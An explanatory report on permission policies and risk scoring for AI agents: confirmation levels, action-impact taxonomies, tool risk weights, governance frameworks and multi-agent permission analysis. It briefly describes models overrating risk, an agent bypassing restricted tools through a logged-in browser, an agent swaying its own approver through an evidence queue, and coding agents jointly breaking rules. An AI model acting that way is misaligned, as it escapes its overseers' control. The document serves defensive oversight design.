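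### OpenAI's levels of confirmation

In its integration guide, OpenAI sorts risky steps by how the user should be involved.

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| The user takes over | The final step of changing a password, bypassing a browser's security warning |
| The agent always asks just before acting | Deleting data, changing permissions, sending or posting, completing a financial transaction, installing downloaded software |
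| The user's original request can be enough | Logging in to a site the user named, uploading or renaming files, accepting "are you sure?" warnings |

OpenAI treats typing sensitive data into a form as sending it, so the agent needs approval before it types. Asking at the final click could be too late, since a web page can transmit text as the agent types it.

ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that OpenAI has since withdrawn, is the best-documented example of supervision and refusal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a "Watch Mode" that paused the agent on sensitive sites, such as email and banking, if the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse to gamble, buy regulated goods or make transfers between financial accounts.

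In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked for confirmation before 91.0% of the actions that required it, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate. For financial transactions, high-stakes messages and changes to permissions, the rate was at least 99.9%. Refusals were less reliable. The agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 92% and 98% for two versions of its predecessor, Operator. These figures don't measure how often the agent asked for confirmation unnecessarily.

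ChatGPT now has a cloud browser. In July 2026, it could open only public pages, and a task stopped if the site required a login or a payment, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. By late August, users could stay logged in to sites, as MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes, and OpenAI listed payments among the steps that need confirmation. A policy can record this change to payments if it is written in terms of effects rather than as a list of interface actions, because paying takes the same clicks as before.

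OpenAI also separates permission to visit a site from approval of what the agent does there. A user can allow an airline's site without approving a booking in advance. A credential can similarly be limited by resource and by operation, and an agent that can log in needs both limits.

### Turning coordinates into a named action

A rule about effects works only if the model or the surrounding program recognises the effect before the click. OpenAI advises developers to enforce confirmation in their own program as well as in the model's instructions. This is fairly easy when the developer knows the page. In one of OpenAI's samples, an agent has to open parcel details on a simple web page. The program locates the "Show pickup details" control and allows left clicks only inside its rectangle. It checks again just before clicking, in case the page has changed, and refuses every other action except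 taking a screenshot. In effect, the program replaces "click" with "show pickup details" and adds a default-deny rule.

No developer can do this for every site an agent might visit. Anthropic therefore offers two general methods in Claude in Chrome. The user can approve each action, or Claude can review each action and block the ones it considers unsafe. These methods have the same drawbacks as manual approval and auto mode in Claude Code.

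OpenAI recommends letting its GPT-6 Astra model write scripts that operate the screen, rather than using the computer tool. One script can go through an entire purchase, so a permission check applied only to the action "run script" can't pause the agent before it places the order. OpenAI solves this by putting the permission checks inside the functions that the script uses to click and type.

### Classifying interface actions by impact

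On an unfamiliar site, a model has to predict what a click will do. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024), from Apple and the University of Washington, was an early attempt to classify such effects. The team drafted a taxonomy for phone apps and revised it in four workshops with 12 experts. The final version has ten dimensions, divided into 35 categories.

| Dimension | What it distinguishes |
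|---|---|
| User intent | Finding information, buying, communicating, changing settings or navigating |
| Impact on the interface | Changes such as new content or a new screen |
| Impact on the user | Effects on knowledge, assets, behaviour or privacy |
| Impact on other users | Shared content, exposed data or a changed opinion of the user |
| Reversibility | Undoing in one step, in several, before a deadline or only with outside help |
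| Rollback effects | Whether undoing leaves traces or has side effects |
| Idempotency | What happens if the agent repeats the action |
| Statefulness | Whether the effect depends on current or outside conditions |
| Execution verification | Whether the app shows that the action worked |
| Impact scope | Whether effects are immediate, lasting or delayed |

The workshops added a dimension for effects on other people, which the draft lacked. They also made reversibility more detailed. For example, a user may be able to retract a message for only two minutes, and an order is easier to cancel before it ships than afterwards.

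Fifteen people then recorded 250 tasks that users might not want an agent to do alone. Annotators labelled these tasks and rated their impact as minimal if an agent could go ahead, moderate if they would want to confirm first, and significant if they would insist on doing the task themselves. Anyone writing a permission policy has to make effectively the same decisions.

Pairs of annotators agreed on the level of impact 95.0% of the time but on reversibility only 55.5% of the time. The impact figure is probably inflated, because the annotators also labelled more than 1,200 tasks from two older datasets, nearly all of them harmless. Still, people seem to agree more easily on whether an agent should ask the user than on why it should.

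GPT-4 did best when given screenshots, examples and step-by-step reasoning, assigning the right level to 58.4% of the new tasks, the highest score of any model. A program that always answered "moderate" would have scored 49.3%. The models often overestimated risk. For example, GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's empty history as significant. Adding the taxonomy to the prompt helped four of the five models, but Gemini 1.5 Flash did best without it.

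Zhang and colleagues labelled whole tasks, which averaged about five screens, so their labels don't identify the click that should trigger a prompt. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, labelled 4,939 individual actions on 193 websites. They express the problem as a function:

*f(S, A, R) → y*

Here *S* is the state of the page, *A* the proposed action, *R* the definitions of the risk levels and *y* the level assigned. Including *S* is what allows two identical clicks to get different answers. The levels are:

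- **SAFE:** trivial effects that the user can undo at once, such as following a link.
- **LOW:** minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a cart.
- **HIGH:** significant or irreversible effects, which may involve other people or legal, financial or ethical risks, such as sending an email or deleting an account.

Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each site looking for everything that changed its state. They carried out an action only if they couldn't judge its risk otherwise, and three reviewers checked the labels. Any element they left unmarked counted as SAFE, so a risky element they overlooked could be mislabeled.

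In the earlier example, the menu would be SAFE, while the order and the account deletion would presumably both be HIGH. These labels are enough for an operator who wants to require approval for both, but too coarse for one who wants to allow orders with approval and forbid deletions.

The strongest models in the study, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, assigned the right level less than 60% of the time and caught fewer than 60% of the HIGH actions. Training on the dataset raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 37% to 80% and the share of HIGH actions it caught from 20% to 76%. The trained model would still let 24 of every 100 high-risk actions run without a prompt. Zheng and colleagues consider even a 5% miss rate unacceptable for payments and legal commitments. Today's much stronger models would probably do better, but these results don't establish by how much.

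More recent taxonomies serve other purposes. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) labels each action by its immediate result, such as "open", "create" or "save", and groups actions into methods and goals. These labels separate an operation from its result, but "create" could cover both making a blank note and submitting an order. *Task-State Governance* (2026) sorts actions by how an agent could recover from them. Its "compensatable" class, between reversible and irreversible, covers actions with lasting effects that a second action can offset, such as sending a mistaken notification and then a cancellation. Waghmare and Sufi's stricter treatment of messages to outsiders is safer for deciding whether an agent should ask first, because the recipient may act on the mistaken message before the cancellation arrives.

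Websites could also add their own confirmation steps. *Affora* (2026) found that these made tasks longer for computer-use agents, but did not measure whether they made the agents safer. An "Are you sure?" box is a weak safeguard on its own, because an agent can click that too.

### Named tools in place of the screen

Much of this difficulty disappears if a service offers the agent narrow tools. "Delete account" and "open menu" are then different calls, and applying the policy doesn't require interpreting a screenshot. According to OpenAI, when ChatGPT uses a connected app, the approval prompt can name the app and the proposed action, and may let the user allow future low-risk actions. ChatGPT may also use a connected app instead of the cloud browser if the app can do the whole task.

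An agent limited to dedicated tools can reach fewer services than one that can use a browser. Many small businesses have a website but no tools for agents, and even a service with tools may leave some operations out, as Railway did with deletion. OpenAI's examples for the cloud browser include checking whether a restaurant has a table, finding an item in a nearby shop and asking businesses for quotes through their web forms. General-purpose tools already account for about half of the downloads in Stein's data, so many developers evidently want agents with this wider reach.

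Named tools also protect the user only if the agent can't get around them. An agent with a calendar tool that can't delete events can still delete them through a browser that is logged in to the same calendar. An operator who needs both the tool and the browser can keep the browser logged out or restrict it to a list of sites. A logged-out browser can't delete the user's events, though it can still submit a public form. If the agent has to log in, a separate account with few permissions is safest, because the site then blocks forbidden operations wherever the agent clicks.

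## Scoring agents by the risk class of their tools

A company with dozens of agents also has to make decisions about each agent as a whole, such as how much testing it needs and who must approve its release. Rules about individual tool calls don't cover these decisions. A common method is to put each of the agent's tools in a risk class, then combine the classes into a rating for the agent.

### Four factors for each tool

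OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* covers the first step. It advises developers to rate every tool low, medium or high, based on factors such as these:

- whether the tool only reads or can also write
- whether anyone can reverse its effects
- which account permissions it requires
- how much money is at stake

The rating triggers an automatic response, such as an extra check before a high-risk function runs or a referral to a person.

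The guide has no rule for combining the factors, which often conflict. Sending an email to a customer is an irreversible write, but it needs only ordinary permissions and moves no money, so one developer could reasonably rate it high risk and another medium.

OpenAI's examples of high-risk actions are cancelling orders, making payments and "authorizing large refunds". Identifying large refunds requires a condition on the refund amount as well as a risk rating for the refund tool.

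### Adding up severity weights

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a score for whole agents at financial institutions, where risk managers already keep an inventory of statistical models and assign each one to a tier. The paper sorts tools into four classes and gives each class a weight.

| Class of tool | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 | Data warehouse queries, dashboards |
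| Reads from an outside service | 1.0 | Market data feeds |
| Writes reversibly | 2.5 | Drafts, writes to a staging database |
| Writes irreversibly | 5.0 | Trades, credit decisions, wire transfers |

Adding up these weights can rank an agent with many low-risk tools as riskier than one with a few high-risk tools. For example, an agent with 40 internal read-only tools scores 40 × 0.5 = 20, while an agent with two wire-transfer tools scores 2 × 5.0 = 10.

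A sum also depends on how finely the developer divides the tools. Replacing one general reading tool with ten narrow ones adds 4.5 points without giving the agent any new ability. An agent whose only tool is a shell would score at most 5.0, the same as an agent with ten dashboards.

Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore cap the sum and blend it with two other scores:

*T = min(Σ w<sub>s</sub>n<sub>s</sub>, 20)*

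*R = 0.6(I × A) + 0.4T*

Here *n<sub>s</sub>* is the number of tools in class *s*, and *w<sub>s</sub>* is the weight of that class. *I* is the agent's impact, the worst harm a wrong output could cause, rated from 1 to 10. *A* is its autonomy, rated from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in the top tier, those from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in the middle tier, and the rest are in the lowest.

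The table applies the formula to the two agents and to a version of the second agent in which a person approves every transfer. The "simple score" is *I × A* plus the uncapped sum of the weights.

| Agent | *I* | *A* | Sum of weights | Simple score | Bounded score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 read-only tools | 2 | 1 | 20 | 22 | 9.2 | Lowest |
| Two wire-transfer tools, no review | 10 | 5 | 10 | 60 | 34.0 | Top |
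| Two wire-transfer tools, every transfer approved | 10 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 10.0 | Lowest |

The bounded formula puts the three agents in a sensible order, but only because of impact and autonomy, which people assign by judgement. The tools still contribute 8.0 points to the harmless agent's score and only 4.0 to the others'.

Tools can add at most 8 points to an agent's score, so having many of them isn't enough to lift an agent out of the lowest tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj present this cap as a safeguard against inflated tool counts, but it also limits how much dangerous tools can raise the score. If a person approves every action, the agent can score at most 0.6 × 10 + 8 = 14.0, so it stays in the lowest tier whatever its tools can do.

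Top-tier agents must pass prompt injection tests and tests of every tool's arguments, while lowest-tier agents need only checks on their outputs. A bank could therefore release a wire-transfer agent with very little testing because a person approves each transfer. Safety would then depend heavily on that person, and in Anthropic's experiment, testers approved about 86% of the clearly dangerous commands they saw.

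### What the simulated inventory showed

Narayanan and Nagaraj applied the formula to 17 simulated agents. Four were in the top tier, six in the middle and seven in the lowest. One of the seven was a document-indexing agent with 60 internal read-only tools. Its simple score was 32, but its bounded score was 9.2 because of the cap.

Tools still affected the tier of agents near a cut-off. Without the tool term, and with the same cut-offs, seven of the 17 agents would have been one tier lower. One of them, which estimates the value of collateral, gets 12.6 points from an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3. Thirteen internal read-only tools would move an agent with those scores into the middle tier, so the formula doesn't entirely remove the problem with counting tools.

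The researchers invented these agents and chose their scores. The simulation therefore confirms that the arithmetic works as designed, but it can't show that agents with higher scores cause more harm.

### What could justify the weights

The paper doesn't derive the four weights from data. Under these weights, one wire-transfer tool is scored as risky as ten internal dashboards, and nothing in the paper supports a ratio of ten over five or a hundred. The paper does describe the cap of 20 as a choice made for the simulation, and says a real institution should calibrate it against operational data.

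The best justification for the weights would be a record of how often tools in each class cause harm and how much that harm costs. Few companies have used agents long enough to have such a record, and the worst losses are rare. Multiplying impact by autonomy has a similar weakness. The autonomy levels are ranks, so an agent at level 4 is not necessarily twice as risky as one at level 2.

A company without such data can at least test whether the weights affect its decisions. Doubling the weight for irreversible writes would raise the two wire-transfer agents' scores to 38.0 and 14.0, but neither would change tier. For these agents, the cap and the cut-offs matter more than the exact weight.

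A simpler method gives the agent the risk class of its most dangerous tool. The wire-transfer agent then ranks above the read-only one without any weights, and splitting a tool into narrower ones can't raise the rating. The rating doesn't reflect how much the agent can read, but a count of tools is also a poor measure of that.

### The TrustX ARC framework

The Responsible AI Institute's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) works on a similar principle but rates the whole agent instead of individual tools. The user scores the agent from 1 to 3 on each of 12 dimensions, including action authority, reversibility, data sensitivity and the ways data can leave. A single 3 or full autonomy makes the agent high-risk, and an agent can be low-risk only if it scores 1 on every dimension.

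The framework also averages the scores, but the average never changes the result. If every score is 1, the average is 1, and if any score is higher, the agent is already at least medium-risk.

Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. Their argument is persuasive for a wire-transfer agent, but the rule leaves little room to distinguish between agents. Of their seven example agents, four are high-risk, three are medium-risk and none is low-risk, not even a coding assistant that only suggests text for a developer to accept.

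The rule also depends on accurate scores. One of the seven agents is a transaction agent, which the paper describes as executing purchases and payments. Under the rubric, full authority to execute transactions scores 3 for action authority, but Liu and colleagues give this agent a 1, the score for read-only or advisory agents. That makes it medium-risk, while a decision-support agent that only gives advice but handles regulated data is high-risk. A 3 would have made the transaction agent high-risk too.

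The paper acknowledges that scoring is subjective and that users may reach different results. Stein's raters often disagreed about much narrower questions, so two companies could easily put the same agent in different tiers.

*For AI Developers* is part of a separate framework, also called ARC, from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. The framework's users list what a system can do, match each function to a capability such as running code, and look up the risks of that capability.

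### Two frameworks without a formula

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) introduces the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a record of what one agent may do in one workflow. Each profile sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, which correspond closely to allow, ask and deny. It also includes a register of consequential events, such as actions with legal or financial effects. For each event, the organisation records whether it is reversible, which checkpoint applies, who approves it and where to escalate a problem.

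The organisation that deploys the agent assigns its risk tier, preferably using the categories it already has for other risks. A deployment owner and a risk owner, both named in the profile, must approve the draft. The tier determines how much evidence the organisation needs before releasing the agent or expanding its authority.

Singapore's framework gives organisations more freedom. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, tells them to assess the range of actions an agent can take, whether those actions are reversible and how autonomous the agent is. The May revision added system complexity and the use of third-party products to this list. Organisations should then limit the agent's tools and access, and require human approval for critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount.

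An organisation can define its own classes within this framework. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* describes how Dayos, an automation company, uses risk tiers for an agent that resolves internal IT requests or passes them to a person.

| Framework | What the organisation records | Who assigns the class | What follows | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
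| World Economic Forum | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, consequential events, tools and MCP connections | The deploying organisation, with approval from a risk owner | Required evidence, checkpoints and sign-offs | No |
| IMDA | The agent's range of actions, their reversibility, its autonomy and other risk factors | The deploying organisation, which can set its own levels | Limits on tools and access, and human approval at significant steps | No |
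| ARC, from Liu and colleagues | An autonomy level, 12 scores and extra risk factors | The user of the framework | Standard, enhanced or rigorous controls, up to outside validation and possibly board approval | No |

None of the three is law, but an organisation can still be liable for what its agent does. Conventus Law makes this point about Singapore, where compliance with the framework is voluntary. A voluntary record can also help a company comply with a binding rule. The World Economic Forum suggests using parts of its profile as evidence of the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires.

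A user who assigns the class has a conflict of interest, because a lower class means less work. The Responsible AI Institute offers independent validation as an alternative to self-assessment. The World Economic Forum's second approver is a cheaper safeguard, though both approvers may work for the same company.

Of the three, the World Economic Forum's profile is the most useful for controlling individual tool calls, because it specifies which actions need a checkpoint. An ARC rating of "high" can determine how much testing an agent gets, but an operator can't turn it into a rule for a particular call.

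### After a tool is added or changed

Adding a tool to an agent can make its old rating wrong. The World Economic Forum treats the addition as a controlled change that requires new evidence and an updated profile. Liu and colleagues tell users to reassess an agent when its tools, capabilities or context change. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose scanning the agent automatically at regular intervals and whenever somebody changes its configuration.

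Recalculating the tool score isn't enough to capture the risk of a new tool. Suppose the agent with 40 read-only tools gains one wire-transfer tool. Its weights now add up to 25, but *T* is capped at 20, so the agent's score stays at 9.2 unless somebody revises the impact or autonomy score. With an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 5, the score would be 38.0, the maximum. Under ARC, adding the wire-transfer tool should raise action authority from 1 to 3 and immediately make the agent high-risk.

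Whoever reviews the change should therefore check several things besides the new tool's class:

- the agent's overall impact and autonomy
- what the new tool makes possible together with the old ones, such as sending out private data the agent could already read
- the scope of any credential that comes with the tool
- existing rules, especially wildcards, that might permit the tool automatically
- whether earlier test results still apply

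*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows what operators can learn about a changed agent from the old version's logs. The method replays each logged run under the proposed change until the new behaviour first differs from the old. If it never differs, the recorded outcome still counts as evidence. If it does differ, the operator needs comparable logged cases or new tests, or must accept a range of possible outcomes.

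The method assumes that nothing else has changed. If a tool's behavior has changed and nobody has declared it, the logged steps no longer represent what the agent would do. Replacing the model can also make old logs nearly useless. In one test, a new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so none of them could be settled from the logs.

Zhao and colleagues didn't test adding a tool, but similar reasoning applies. The agent made every logged decision without the new tool, so the logs contain no evidence of how the agent would use it. An operator could rerun the agent on the same inputs with the new tool listed. The old results would still be useful for runs where the agent made the same calls, and the operator could focus new tests on the other runs.

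This is easier if the operator saves copies of the environment in advance. In experiments with changes to an approval check, Zhao and colleagues reran only the affected runs from such copies. The reruns led to the same decisions as live tests, with about half the agent calls that a suitably sized live test would have needed. Logs should also record when any harm occurred, because an operator who knows only that a run ended badly can't tell whether a stricter check would have stopped the agent in time.

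The Responsible AI Institute's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* warns that a vendor can update a model, change the format of an API's responses or withdraw a tool, and that the effects may stay hidden until something goes wrong. A scan of the agent's configuration would miss some changes, such as a tool that keeps its name but behaves differently, so operators also need to repeat their tests periodically.

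### Permissions spread across several agents

Rating agents one at a time can miss what they can do together. Suppose one agent can read customer records and write to a shared folder, but can't send anything outside the company. A second agent can read the folder and email outsiders, but can't open the records. If the first agent copies a record into the folder, the second can email it to outsiders, although neither agent could do this alone.

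ARC gives a multi-agent system the highest tier of any agent in it, so two medium-risk agents make a medium-risk system even if their combined permissions are dangerous. The World Economic Forum has a better rule for delegation, which lets an agent working for another use only the permissions that both hold. Under this rule, the second agent could not send email on the first agent's behalf. But the rule doesn't apply if the second agent picks up new files from the folder every hour, because neither agent has delegated anything.

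*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) offers a way to find such combinations before deployment. Two agents are connected if one can write to something the other reads, or if they can message each other. Parisel counts messages as connecting agents in both directions, because even a reply to a request can carry a prompt injection.

The method then measures how far apart two agents' permissions are in the company's structure. For actions *a* and *b* on different resources, the distance is

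*d(a, b) = F × 2<sup>−(2D + 1)</sup>*

*D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. *F* runs from 1 to 2 and increases with the sensitivity of the resources. A connection counts as influence if the largest relevant distance between the agents' permissions reaches a threshold the company sets. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes its own actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. In the shared-folder example, the first agent's effective autonomy would include sending email if the distance reached the threshold.

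The method looks for three dangerous patterns:

- **Authorization composition:** an agent can approve access for another agent that it also influences.
- **Decision manipulation:** an agent can influence the agent that approves its access.
- **Cross-domain exposure:** connected agents can together reach areas that the company wants to keep separate.

Parisel illustrates the second pattern with one agent that requests a release and another that decides on it. The requesting agent writes to the evidence queue that the deciding agent reads. Each permission looks reasonable by itself, but the requesting agent can influence the decision by choosing what to put in the queue.

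The largest relevant distance is between a market-risk report in Finance and a deployment policy in Engineering. Both departments belong to Operations, at depth 1, and *F* is 1.75, so the distance is 1.75 × 2<sup>−3</sup> = 0.21875. The threshold in the example is also 0.21875, so the connection barely counts. At a threshold of 0.22, the method wouldn't report the manipulation, although the agents would have the same permissions.

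Choosing the threshold therefore takes as much judgement as choosing the severity weights. Distance in a company's structure is also an imperfect measure of danger, because two agents within one finance team could have the same relationship and fall far below the threshold, even if a false approval there would cost millions. A company should probably check every case in which one agent approves another's access, whatever the distance.

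Parisel describes the method as a conservative screen, so a connection means only that influence is possible. Finding out what actually happens requires testing the agents together. Zhao and colleagues did this with two coding agents, where the second continued from the files the first had left. Runs in which both agents broke the rules were four times as common as their separate rates would predict if their violations were independent. But testing the second agent from a clean start overstated its harm rate, which was 17.8% in that test and 11.5% when it followed the first.

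Parisel recommends repeating the analysis whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change. If the analysis shows a dangerous combination, the company can change the agents' permissions or the workflow. For the release decision, the deciding agent could take its evidence directly from the test system, which the requesting agent can't write to.
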